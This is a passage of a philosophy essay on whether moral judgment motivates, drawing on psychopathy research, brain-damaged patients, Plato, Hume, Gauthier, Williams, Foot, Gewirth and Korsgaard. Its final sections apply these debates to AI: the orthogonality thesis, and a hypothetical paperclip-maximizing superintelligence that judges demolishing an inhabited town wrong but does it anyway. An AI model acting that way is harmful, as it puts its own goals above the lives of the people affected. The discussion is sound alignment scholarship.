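|---|---|
| Both kinds of test together | 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22) |
| Dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Published studies | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Results ranged from −0.41 in one sample to 0.67 in another. Marshall and her colleagues take the low average correlation as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit, and mention that psychopaths may understand morality and not care. That is a reasonable reading of the average, but fewer than 400 of the participants belonged to samples of offenders, so the analysis is mostly about ordinary people who are somewhat colder or more reckless than others.

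The scoring is also odd for this purpose, because it treats willingness to push the man off the footbridge as a sign of abnormal judgment, even though many utilitarian philosophers would push him on principle.

### Caring less or condemning less

Someone who hurts people because he sees nothing wrong with it isn't an amoralist. In a second analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and her colleagues found that those higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) when deciding what is right or wrong. Some of them may simply condemn fewer acts than other people, and act accordingly.

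*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of social rules, the traits should have had the same link with both sets of answers. The results suggested that both knowledge of what society condemns and personal standards contribute to the link. Neither helps the externalist, who needs examples of people who know what society condemns, condemn it themselves, and still don't mind doing it.

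She also needs evidence about their motives, and most of these researchers didn't collect any. Cima and her colleagues relied partly on the psychopaths' crimes to infer that they didn't care. But a man can rob someone while having a faint wish not to, and even a faint wish satisfies simple internalism.

Some evidence goes beyond crimes. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* reports experiments on reactions that occur in less than a second, too fast to control. Moral wrongs set off negative reactions in prisoners low in psychopathy but little or no such reaction in prisoners high in psychopathy, who reacted normally to other unpleasant things. This looks more like Ruth's indifference than general coldness does. Still, a quick negative reaction isn't the same as motivation. Tomas, who gave up fish after hearing an argument, might have no reaction to a picture of a suffocating cod.

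Even a psychopath with no moral motivation might not refute Smith's view, since Smith expects irrational people to lack that motivation. Montello argues that psychopaths have rational deficits as well as emotional ones, and examines evidence about how they process language, pay attention and control impulses. If she is right, psychopaths are poor examples of Brink's amoralist, a clear-headed person who asks why she should care about morality.

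### Whether philosophers choose the studies that suit them

In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jalava and Griffiths accuse philosophers of misreading this literature. Many philosophers have argued that psychopaths aren't morally responsible, on the grounds that research shows serious impairments in their moral reasoning. Jalava and Griffiths reply that the studies don't show this. They say philosophers have relied especially on Blair's work and paid too little attention to studies that found no difference between psychopaths and non-psychopaths. They think the data are too inconsistent to support any conclusion about responsibility yet, including the moderate one that psychopaths are partly responsible.

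The charge seems fair. Blair's experiment involved twenty men, and a philosopher who cites it without mentioning the later study of 109 prisoners misleads readers. But externalists can be selective too. The title of the paper by Cima and her colleagues sounds like a proof of externalism, though the paper's evidence is how 14 psychopaths answered a question about what they would do.

According to *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025), many writers now agree that controlled experiments do not settle whether psychopaths have the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

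### The patient EVR

A psychopath may never have learned what other people mean by "wrong", like a woman blind from birth who uses colour words. People who suffer brain damage as adults avoid this difficulty. Someone who injures his brain at thirty-five already had the concept, like a painter who goes blind at fifty, and anyone who claims he lost it would have to explain how.

The best-known case is a man whom doctors called EVR, an accountant who was married with children and respected at work and in his church. When he was thirty-five, surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on his frontal lobes, and they also had to remove damaged tissue, much of it in the ventromedial region. His IQ remained well above average. But he lost one job after another, put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and he remarried against his family's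 advice and soon divorced again. He could spend hours comparing the menus, seating and management of restaurants and still not decide where to eat.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They gave him social problems and asked him to think of solutions, predict consequences and work out how to reach a goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. On Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, he reasoned at a level many adults never reach. But after listing many sensible options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

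Damasio and his colleagues had also measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when people sweat and is a common sign of emotional arousal. They showed pictures of disasters, mutilated bodies and nudity to patients with damage like EVR's. The patients reacted normally to a sudden loud noise but hardly at all to the pictures, though they knew the pictures were disturbing. But when the experimenters asked them to describe what they saw, the reactions largely returned.

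### Roskies's argument

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against internalism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before their injuries, the patients understood moral words and made moral judgments as other people do.
2. The injuries left their language, their general knowledge and their moral reasoning intact, so they still make moral judgments.
3. They often fail to act on these judgments, and they lack the bodily responses that normally go with being motivated.
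4. So they make moral judgments that don't motivate them.
5. Strong internalism implies that this is impossible, so it is false.

Roskies's argument is more careful than one based only on bad behaviour, because the skin-conductance results are meant to rule out the possibility that the patients have a moral motive that other motives outweigh. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) accepts that such patients are counterexamples to strong internalism if Roskies has described their state of mind correctly.

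Later evidence weakens the second step. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage. The patients agreed with other people about most cases but were more willing to accept acts like pushing the man off the footbridge. Cima and her colleagues describe the deficit as highly selective. Roskies can reply that these patients still make moral judgments, even if some are unusual. But the injury seems to affect some of those judgments as well as the motivation to act on them, so we can't treat the patients' moral judgment as fully intact.

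### Whether the patients lack motivation

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the patients may keep some moral motivation. EVR's life supports this. Most of his disastrous decisions were imprudent rather than wicked, and he harmed himself at least as much as he harmed anyone else. Adults with this kind of damage don't usually become violent, as they might if they no longer cared about other people at all.

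The skin-conductance results don't show whether the patients lacked moral motivation. They measure arousal, and people do many things with little or no arousal, such as paying a gas bill. Someone who looks at a photograph of a flood victim in a laboratory also can't help the victim, so his lack of arousal tells us little about whether he would help a neighbour whose house had flooded. And the patients did react when they had to describe the pictures, so they hadn't entirely lost the capacity to react.

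The way the patients live gives Roskies better evidence. If someone repeatedly agrees that he ought to do something, has no strong reason against it and never does it, he starts to look unmotivated. But EVR couldn't choose a restaurant either, though he presumably wanted to eat. He seems to have had trouble turning any judgment or wish into a decision, and in that respect he resembles the depressed woman more than Ruth.

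So it matters which internalism Roskies is attacking, because conditional internalists can exempt EVR just as they exempt the depressed woman. Montello reports that Roskies thinks Smith's version is too weak to make for a fruitful debate, and that Kennett and Fine seem to think she has attacked a straw man. Roskies has a point if "practically irrational" just means "unmoved by one's moral judgments", since Smith's claim would then be empty. But we can show that EVR is practically irrational without mentioning morality, since he is bad at running his life by anyone's standards, including his own.

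### Whether the patients make the right kind of judgment

Kennett and Fine also question whether the tests measure the judgments that internalism is about. Internalists claim that a person is motivated when she judges that she herself ought to do something in her current situation. When EVR says that a man should steal the drug for his wife, he is judging what somebody else should do in a story. EVR might know that people should arrive at work on time and still never think "I ought to leave now" when it is time to go.

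His remark that he wouldn't know what to do gives this some support. If he never reaches a conclusion about his own case, he has no judgment that could fail to move him. Roskies can answer that someone who applies principles so well to imaginary people would probably apply them to himself, at least when his wife pointed out the time. It is hard to believe that he never agreed he ought to go. Still, nobody seems to have tested this by following such patients through an ordinary day and asking them what they ought to be doing.

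Michael Cholbi objected in 2006 that the patients may not have moral beliefs. He argued in part that their injuries impair their ability to understand minds, including their own, so we shouldn't trust what they say about their beliefs. Roskies replied that Cholbi had misread the evidence about that ability and couldn't explain the patients' behaviour without attributing moral beliefs to them.

Her argument seems stronger. Besides reporting moral beliefs, EVR gives reasons, compares cases and foresees objections, all of which he could do even if he were very poor at introspection. Cholbi could argue more plausibly that we judge what people believe partly by what they do. But then EVR's inaction would count against his having the belief, and we could no longer separate the question of what he believes from whether he is motivated.

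### The circularity problem

A researcher who tests internalism on patients is looking for a moral judgment without motivation, and so must first decide which of a patient's statements express moral judgments. If motivation is part of what makes something a moral judgment, an unmotivated patient hasn't made one, however well he reasons, so no patient could be a counterexample.

If an internalist denies that psychopaths make moral judgments simply because they aren't motivated, she can't also support her view with Blair's finding that they confuse moral and conventional rules. She would have denied that they made moral judgments even if they had got every answer right. Externalists can beg the question too. If they assume that speaking sensibly about right and wrong is enough for moral judgment, the first articulate patient who doesn't care refutes internalism without any test of his understanding.

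The best way to resolve this is for both sides to agree on signs of moral judgment before looking at motivation. A person might have to judge some acts wrong whatever the authorities say, explain why by mentioning the victims, reach judgments about new cases, and sometimes disagree with the people around her. Neither side has to accept these signs as a definition of moral judgment. But if a patient showed all of them and plainly didn't care, an internalist could reject the case only by relying on her own theory, as she has to with Ines.

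Such a patient would threaten some versions of internalism more than others. Jesse Prinz defends an explicitly testable version. He treats internalism as the psychological claim that moral judgments in fact involve emotions that move people.

| Version | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | Someone who passes agreed tests of moral judgment and has no moral motivation | EVR comes close on judgment, but the evidence about his motivation is indirect |
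| Smith's practicality requirement | The same, in someone who is otherwise practically rational | EVR can't manage his own affairs, and psychopaths may have rational deficits too |
| Communal internalism | A whole community of such people | Individual patients have no bearing on it |
| Prinz's psychological internalism | Normal moral judgment in people who lack the relevant emotions | On average, people high in psychopathy answer only slightly differently from others |

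### Prinz's empirical case

Prinz thinks philosophers' intuitions about amoralists can't settle the dispute by themselves. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes his argument, experiments strongly support sentimentalism, sentimentalism seems to entail internalism, and so the experiments support internalism too. The two views are linked because emotions motivate. If judging that stealing is wrong consists partly in feeling guilty at the thought of stealing, the judgment already includes some motivation not to steal.

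This version is weaker than the conceptual one. It leaves open whether some other creature could judge without feeling, and an externalist like Brink could accept it, because he denies only that the connection is conceptual. But if it is true, human amoralists are impossible, or at least people like Ines differ from the rest of us in how they judge as well as in how much they care.

Sentimentalists point to experiments in which emotions changed people's moral verdicts. Cima and her colleagues mention several. For example, people judge acts more severely when an experimenter has made them feel disgust, and people in a good mood are more willing to let someone be used for the greater good. Brain scans also show activity in areas associated with emotion when people read moral dilemmas.

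The disgust findings have not held up well. In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined the available experiments and found that disgust had only a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results. Even a large effect wouldn't show that emotion is part of the judgment. Cima and her colleagues suggest that some other process may produce the judgment that an act is wrong, while emotion affects how serious it seems. Emotions may also follow from judgments, as when someone works out that a colleague has cheated her and only then gets angry.

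Kennett thinks psychopaths lack moral motivation because they have no real principles, whereas Prinz thinks it is because they lack empathy. On Kennett's account, people who hold principles are sensitive to conflicts between those principles and what they plan to do, and psychopaths lack this sensitivity. This account would also connect moral judgment with motivation, but only if moral judgment has to rest on principles, which some philosophers deny.

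If Prinz is right, people with blunted emotions will make abnormal moral judgments, or none. The small differences found by Marshall and her colleagues count against his view to some extent. Larsen mentions a possible interpretation on which they seem to falsify theories of this kind, but that is too strong, since most of the participants weren't psychopaths, and psychopaths may have weak emotions rather than none. Prinz could reply that psychopaths who give normal answers are only reporting what other people condemn. He would then need a way to tell such reports from real judgments without checking for emotion, or experiments could no longer test his internalism.

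## Whether a powerful amoralist has any reason to be moral

Suppose externalists are right that Ines sincerely judges bonded labour wrong without caring about it. She may still be making a mistake by not caring. Most people have some reason to behave decently even if morality means nothing to them, because otherwise they could go to prison or lose their friends. To find out whether there is any further reason, philosophers imagine people who are too powerful or too well hidden to face these consequences.

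### The ring and the knave

In Book II of *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon tell the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and seizes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both men would steal and kill as they pleased.

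The prediction comes with a theory of justice, on which people would most like to wrong others and escape punishment, and would least like to suffer wrongs they can't avenge. Few can secure the best outcome, so they agree to give it up to avoid the worst. Anyone strong enough to ignore this compromise would be mad to accept it.

Glaucon says he doesn't believe this theory, but he wants Socrates to refute it without appealing to rewards. He therefore describes an unjust man whom everyone thinks just, and who gets power, wealth and his choice of wife. He compares this man with a just man whom everyone thinks unjust, and who is whipped, racked, blinded and finally impaled. Socrates has to show that the just man is still better off.

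Socrates answers that justice is a condition of the soul, which has three parts: reason, appetite, and a "spirited" part that seeks honour. In a just person each part does its own work, and appetite and spirit accept the rule of reason. Injustice is then like an illness, and nobody would want a diseased soul even if it came with political power. Socrates' main example is the tyrant, who always wants more than he can get. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, explains that such a man has no friends because he has to dominate everyone he meets and can't care about another person's good for that person's sake.

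Socrates also argues that the philosopher's life is the most pleasant. The philosopher has experienced the pleasures of learning, honour and appetite, and so is the best judge of which is greatest. McAleer doubts that philosophers know much about being honoured, since Socrates himself complains that the public slanders them.

David Sachs raised a more serious objection in 1963, arguing that Socrates changes the subject. Glaucon asked why anyone should act justly, and Socrates explains why anyone should want an orderly soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Socrates still has to show that people with orderly souls both refrain from injustice and do what justice requires. He barely argues for the first claim and doesn't explicitly address the second. Perhaps he assumes that people with orderly souls have had a good upbringing,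 or that their knowledge of the good moves them to act well.

Ines is a harder case for Plato than the tyrant. Her desires are modest and steady, she plans years ahead, and she may be a loyal friend to the other growers. Plato could say that her soul is out of order because she uses her reason to serve her love of money. But he would then need to show that someone with a well-ordered soul would care about the children who pick her grapes, the step Sachs finds missing.

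Hume gave a more ordinary version of the problem in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thinks kindness and good humour generally make a person happier, but he allows a possible exception for justice, which for him mostly concerns property and promises. A "sensible knave" sees that society needs these rules and usually keeps them, but breaks them when he can gain a lot without doing noticeable damage. An executor who finds unrecorded cash, for instance, could pocket it without making anyone less willing to trust executors.

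Hume admits that someone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He points out that knaves often become careless and ruin themselves. Even those who succeed, he says, have given up a good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The danger of exposure is a good reason for the executor to hesitate, but not for Gyges. And a knave loses his good opinion of himself only if he thinks badly of cheats. Hume seems to recognize this, since he says that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost "a considerable motive to virtue". He explains well why honest people are lucky to be honest, but he gives Ines no reason to become honest.

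### When cooperation pays

David Gauthier tried to give the knave a reason he would have to accept. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argues that people who care only about their own interests do better if they are willing to keep fair agreements, even when they could gain by cheating.

Suppose Ines and her neighbour Marta both water their vines from a small lake. Each has promised to take only half of what the lake can supply, but each could secretly pump more at night. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with Ines's first.

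| | Marta keeps her promise | Marta pumps at night |
|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps her promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ines pumps at night | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Marta keeps her promise, Ines gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If Marta cheats, Ines gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. So cheating is better for Ines whatever Marta does, and the same holds for Marta. But if they both cheat, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being honest.

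If Ines and Marta share the lake for many years, prudence may be enough to keep them honest. Suppose Marta would respond to one theft by pumping freely every year afterward. Ines would get 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, so after three years she would have a total of 7 instead of 9. This threat won't stop the sensible knave, who cheats only when nobody will find out. Gauthier replies that people can often tell when someone is ready to cheat, and they won't make agreements with him.

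Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* cheats whenever cheating pays. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and otherwise looks after herself. Suppose that half the population is of each type. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time and get 3 each. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and gets 5 while she gets 0. In all other meetings both sides get 1. The averages are then:

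- Constrained maximizer: ½(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + ½(0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.7
- Straightforward maximizer: ½(0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) + ½(1) = 1.4

So constrained maximizers do better than cheats only while cheats are fairly easy to spot. If cheats fooled their victims 40% of the time, they would average 1.8 and constrained maximizers 1.6. The two do equally well when cheats fool their victims 32% of the time.

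Critics object that even if people benefit from being *disposed* to keep agreements, it may not be rational to keep a particular one. Once Marta has kept her promise, Ines can still gain 2 by breaking hers. Gauthier thinks an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. That seems doubtful, because someone might also benefit from being disposed to carry out insane threats, and carrying one out could still be insane.

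Suppose we accept Gauthier's argument anyway, but Ines now buys the land upstream and builds a dam. She can divert the river before it reaches the lake, which gives her 5 and Marta 0 whatever Marta does. If she shares the water, she gets at most 3. Even if Marta can read her character perfectly, it makes no difference, because Marta has nothing she could refuse her. Being trustworthy, which used to raise Ines's payoff from 1 to 3, now lowers it by at least 2.

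The argument would stop applying to her even if she had less power than this, as long as she could secure more than 3 on her own. If the dam could secure her only 2, she would still do better to share. She might worry that the dam will burst one day and that she will need Marta's goodwill, but this gives her a reason to be fair only to the extent that she expects to become weaker.

Gauthier accepts that his theory leaves out animals and people who can't contribute to anyone's advantage. Hume holds a similar view of justice, which he bases entirely on its usefulness to society. He says that its rules spread as separate societies find it convenient to deal with each other, and that they "lose their force" beyond the point where they are useful. He also imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require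 us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. The bonded children are in much the same position relative to Ines, and she doesn't feel the humanity Hume relies on.

### The man who is cruel to his wife

Ines may have a reason to free the children even if doing so would get her nothing she wants. Bernard Williams denied this in a 1979 paper, *Internal and External Reasons*, which became the standard defence of reasons internalism.

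Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing desires, loyalties, projects and emotional tendencies. On this view, a person can want to do something and still have no reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic, for example, has no reason to drink petrol he has mistaken for gin, because he would stop if he knew what it was. People can also have reasons they don't know about, as when a sick woman has a reason to take a drug she has never heard of.

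Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly. When we tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, namely that she is his wife, he answers that he really doesn't care. Nothing else he cares about would change his mind either, however long and clearly he thought. Williams is willing to call him selfish, brutal and much else, but sees no point in adding that he *has a reason* to treat her better, because that suggests he has overlooked something, and he hasn't. Williams suspects that people who insist he has such a reason are bluffing.

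He argues that reasons must be able to explain what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the usual reconstruction: a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, nobody can be motivated without a suitable desire, and so reasons depend on desires. The entry objects that this argument uses "able to motivate" in two senses. A reason would plausibly motivate the husband if he were rational or virtuous. But the conclusion follows only if the reason could motivate him *with the psychology he actually has*, and reasons externalists deny that it must, since his brutality may be what keeps a good reason from moving him.

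Stephen Finlay instead reads Williams as claiming that to call a fact a reason is to say that it would explain why the person acted if he deliberated soundly. The wife's misery then can't be a reason for this husband, since it wouldn't explain anything he did. This is a better argument, but an externalist can reply that a reason explains why an act is *worth doing*, whether or not anyone does it.

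Reasons externalists say that his wife's misery gives the husband a reason to be kind, even though he can't appreciate that reason. They point out that we already think this way about belief. A mother who can't face the evidence against her son still has a reason to believe that he stole the money. They also appeal to prudence. Someone who is going to Israel in six months and will regret knowing no Hebrew seems to have a reason to study now, even if she doesn't now care about that future regret.

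These examples make it harder to dismiss the externalist's reason as a bluff. But internalists can point to a difference between the mother and the husband. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who ignores evidence fails by a standard that comes with having beliefs at all. It isn't obvious that actions have a similar standard.

On Williams's own explanation, we blame people like the husband because blame may give them a reason they didn't have before. Most people want others to respect them, so if the husband secretly cares what his brother thinks of him, his brother's anger gives him a reason to change. Blame works badly on powerful people. Nobody can blame Gyges for what they don't know he did, and Ines doesn't want the children's respect.

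### Foot's villain

Reasons internalism and moral rationalism (the view that a duty always comes with a reason) together imply that Ines does nothing wrong unless freeing the children would serve something she cares about. Anyone who thinks bonded labour is wrong regardless of what Ines wants seems to need to give up one of the two views. Mark Schroeder suggests that we might be able to keep both, because any desire at all might give a person some reason to act morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pessimistic assessment of this idea, citing promises made to people who are powerless to retaliate. We can easily describe desires that would give a person no reason to keep such promises, and Ines's seem to be an example.

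Philippa Foot rejected moral rationalism in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had taught that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to us regardless of what we want. Foot replied that rules of etiquette are categorical in this sense too. A rule that guests must reply to invitations still applies to a guest who thinks etiquette is silly, but nobody supposes that this alone gives him a reason to obey it. Moral rules also apply to the amoral man, and Foot thought it takes a further argument to show that they give him a reason to obey them.

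Philippa Foot didn't think anyone had found an argument showing that an amoral man must be irrational. She held that people act irrationally when they in some way defeat their own purposes, and an amoral man may not be doing that. We can call him a villain, but we can't accuse him of inconsistency. Some readers feared this would weaken morality. Foot replied that people can devote themselves to justice because they care about it, like volunteers in an army rather than conscripts. She later gave up this position and argued, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), that recognizing moral reasons is part of being practically rational.

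Foot's 1972 view can account for Ines easily. On this view, bonded labour is wrong, Ines knows it, and she isn't irrational. Many people want to criticise Ines further, but their wanting to isn't evidence that a further criticism is justified. Foot doesn't ask us to excuse Ines or to be any slower to stop her.

### Whether acting at all commits her to morality

Some philosophers have looked for a standard that applies to everyone who acts, as the standard of truth applies to everyone who believes something. If having purposes commits a person to morality, Ines is committed to it even if she doesn't care about it.

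Alan Gewirth gave the most detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). It asks each agent what she has to accept from her own point of view. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, follows a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, which runs roughly like this:

1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, in whatever sense makes me pursue it.
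3. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has it.

Gewirth concludes that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as her own. He calls this the principle of generic consistency. If he is right, Ines contradicts herself whenever she keeps a child in the vineyard.

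The fifth step seems to be the weakest. An escaped murderer needs his freedom for everything he plans to do and wants the police to leave him alone, but he may also think they have every right to arrest him. If so, he regards his freedom as necessary without claiming a right to it. Gewirth would answer that the murderer then has to accept other people's interference with something he can't do without. The murderer does accept that they may interfere, and he runs anyway. Ines could likewise defend the freedom she needs without thinking that anyone else is obliged to respect it.

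Christine Korsgaard's argument, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from reflection instead:

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, a person needs some conception of who she is, such as a mother, a doctor or a Catholic, under which some acts are worth doing.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any identity she would have no reasons at all.
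4. She needs one because she is a reflective human being. So when she treats any of them as giving her reasons, she is also valuing her own humanity.
5. Reasons are by nature shareable. If her humanity gives reasons to her, it gives reasons to others, and theirs gives reasons to her.
6. So she must value humanity in everyone.

Ines thinks of herself as a grower and a good businesswoman, and Korsgaard would say that she is therefore already committed to valuing the children. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Korsgaard supports it by comparing reasons with the meanings of words, which can't be private to one speaker. But a reason can be public, in that everyone understands it, without being a reason for everyone. Marta understands Ines's reason for wanting the river, but it doesn't give Marta a reason to help her get it. G. A. Cohen raised another difficulty with the example of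 a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects on what he does and has a firm identity, but that identity requires him to kill people.

David Enoch thinks arguments like Korsgaard's would fail even if every step were sound. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who accepts that agents are committed to morality and concludes that she isn't an agent. She is a "shmagent", someone who does nearly everything agents do but lacks whatever commits them to morality. To criticize her, we would need to show that she has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the nature of agency can't supply that reason.

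Defenders of these arguments reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because asking "why should I be an agent?" is looking for reasons, and only agents do that. Enoch answers that a thing can be inescapable without having any authority over us. A conscript who can't leave the army needn't have any reason to want it to win. This seems right, but it doesn't help the amoralist as much as it may appear to. Enoch is a moral realist who thinks that there are reasons to be moral, but that they don't come from agency.

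Sharon Street draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks that a person's reasons depend on what they already value, so she accepts that Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people, although the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up. She tries to make this easier to believe by pointing out how strange he would have to be. He would have no fears, attachments or moments of pity that conflicted with his cruelty. The real Caligula presumably did, and so could have been wrong about his reasons.

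If Gewirth or Korsgaard were right, this Caligula would be impossible, because anyone who acts for reasons would be incoherent unless he respected other people. Smith's convergence claim would also rule him out. But none of the three has found a contradiction in what Caligula wants. There may still be one, but the burden of proof seems to fall on those who say there is, since his desires, as described, look consistent.

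### Gewirth's argument and artificial agents

Kornai, a computer scientist, hopes to use Gewirth's argument to limit what artificial agents will do. He thinks any machine with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality would act for purposes, so the argument would apply to it whatever its goals were. He compares this with geometry, where no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its abilities or goals. Kornai would like to bind machines to morality in the same way, provided that someone can turn Gewirth's reasoning into a formal proof. E. J. Bond had complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error. Kornai replies that this is the point, because more competent agents would then be less wicked.

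In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized a version of the argument and checked it by computer. But such a check can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone who rejects the step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it will reject whichever premise in the formal version allows that step.

The comparison with geometry also fails, because a machine cannot square the circle but could violate Gewirth's principle, at worst contradicting itself. Kornai sees part of this problem. He quotes Robert Nozick's remark that a person willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily", and he notes that people live with contradictions all the time. He suggests that machines that respect the principle might be fitter than those that don't, and would restrain them. To show this, he would also need to prove that no system of reasoning can get ahead of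 the others without also proving Gewirth's conclusion. He calls his remarks on the subject speculative.

Kornai also worries that a machine might accept the principle but not apply it to us. Few people think termites or earthworms have purposes that deserve respect, and a much more intelligent machine might see humans the same way. He suggests building machines that can recognize human agency and value this ability highly. But then safety would depend partly on what the designers made the machine value, and the proof was supposed to work whatever it valued.

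Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, mentions Kornai's proposal as an example of the surprisingly common belief that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He argues, without examining the steps of Gewirth's argument, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals. For example, designers with immoral goals who expected their machine to become moral would do everything they could to prevent that, and it would be odd if every such attempt had to fail.

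Armstrong and Gewirth could both be right, because Gewirth's conclusion is about what an agent must accept to be consistent and Armstrong's is about what an agent might pursue. A machine could be logically committed to respecting people and still go on harming them, just as Ines would if Gewirth had refuted her. Kornai's argument requires the machine to notice the contradiction and to care enough about consistency to change what it does.

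## Whether internalism implies that a superintelligence would act morally

Motivational internalism seems to supply what Kornai's argument lacks. It holds that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it. If that is true, a machine that reached the right moral conclusions would automatically care about them. A superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, would presumably reach those conclusions, so it might seem that enough intelligence would make a machine good.

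According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily act morally. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

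Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible intelligent agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. The strong form is more useful for predicting what machines will do, because if only a damaged mind could pursue paperclips, engineers trying to build a very capable mind would be less likely to end up with a paperclip maximizer.

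### From moral truth to moral action

The mathematician Olle Häggström noticed that three views from metaethics seem to refute the thesis if they are all true. He discussed moral realism as a challenge to it in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and returned to the subject in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). With the usual form of internalism, the argument is:

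1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths, and a superintelligence would.
3. So if a superintelligence morally ought to do something, it will judge that it ought to.
4. Necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is to some extent motivated to do it.
5. So a superintelligence will be to some extent motivated to do whatever it morally ought to do.
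6. So it will act morally.

Häggström calls the combination of realism, knowable moral truth and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but admits that most of his defence of the orthogonality thesis would fail if it did.

The philosophical premises have considerable support among metaethicists. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reports that about 65% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey favoured moral realism and about 41% favoured internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

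### How a moral motive can lose

The last step doesn't follow, because internalists usually claim only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which other motives can outweigh.

Suppose a machine assigns a weight of 1 to each paperclip and 5,000 to avoiding a wrong act. It can demolish an inhabited town for its steel or buy scrap instead.

| Plan | Weight from paperclips | Weight from avoiding wrong | Total |
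|---|---|---|---|
| Demolish the town | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Buy scrap | 900,000 | 5,000 | 905,000 |

The machine judges that demolishing the town would be wrong and has some motivation not to, but demolishes it anyway. Its moral motive is real, because it would have spared the town if that had meant losing fewer than 5,000 paperclips. This satisfies internalism, which requires only that the motive have some weight.

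Whether a small moral motive would protect us from a very powerful machine depends on how the machine weighs its goals. A small motive might be enough, since the machine could spare the Earth and still use the rest of the galaxy. But if it wants to make paperclips and would give up at most 5,000 of them to act morally, it would not spare the Earth, because even that tiny fraction of the galaxy's material would make far more than 5,000.

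Häggström avoids this gap by assuming a stronger internalism in his Tall Order, one that "compels" any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the moral truth to act on it. This makes the argument valid, but it requires moral judgment to override every other motive, which many philosophers think is too strong a claim. So we can infer little from the survey figure for internalism about how many philosophers accept Häggström's version.

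Dung uses "strong internalism" for the claim that moral judgment motivates without further conditions. Klocksiem (2020), in *Moral Rationalism and Moral Motivation*, reserves "strong" for the claim that moral judgment motivates *overridingly*, and calls the ordinary internalist claim weak. A reader who took Dung's term in Klocksiem's sense would mistakenly think that the argument succeeds.

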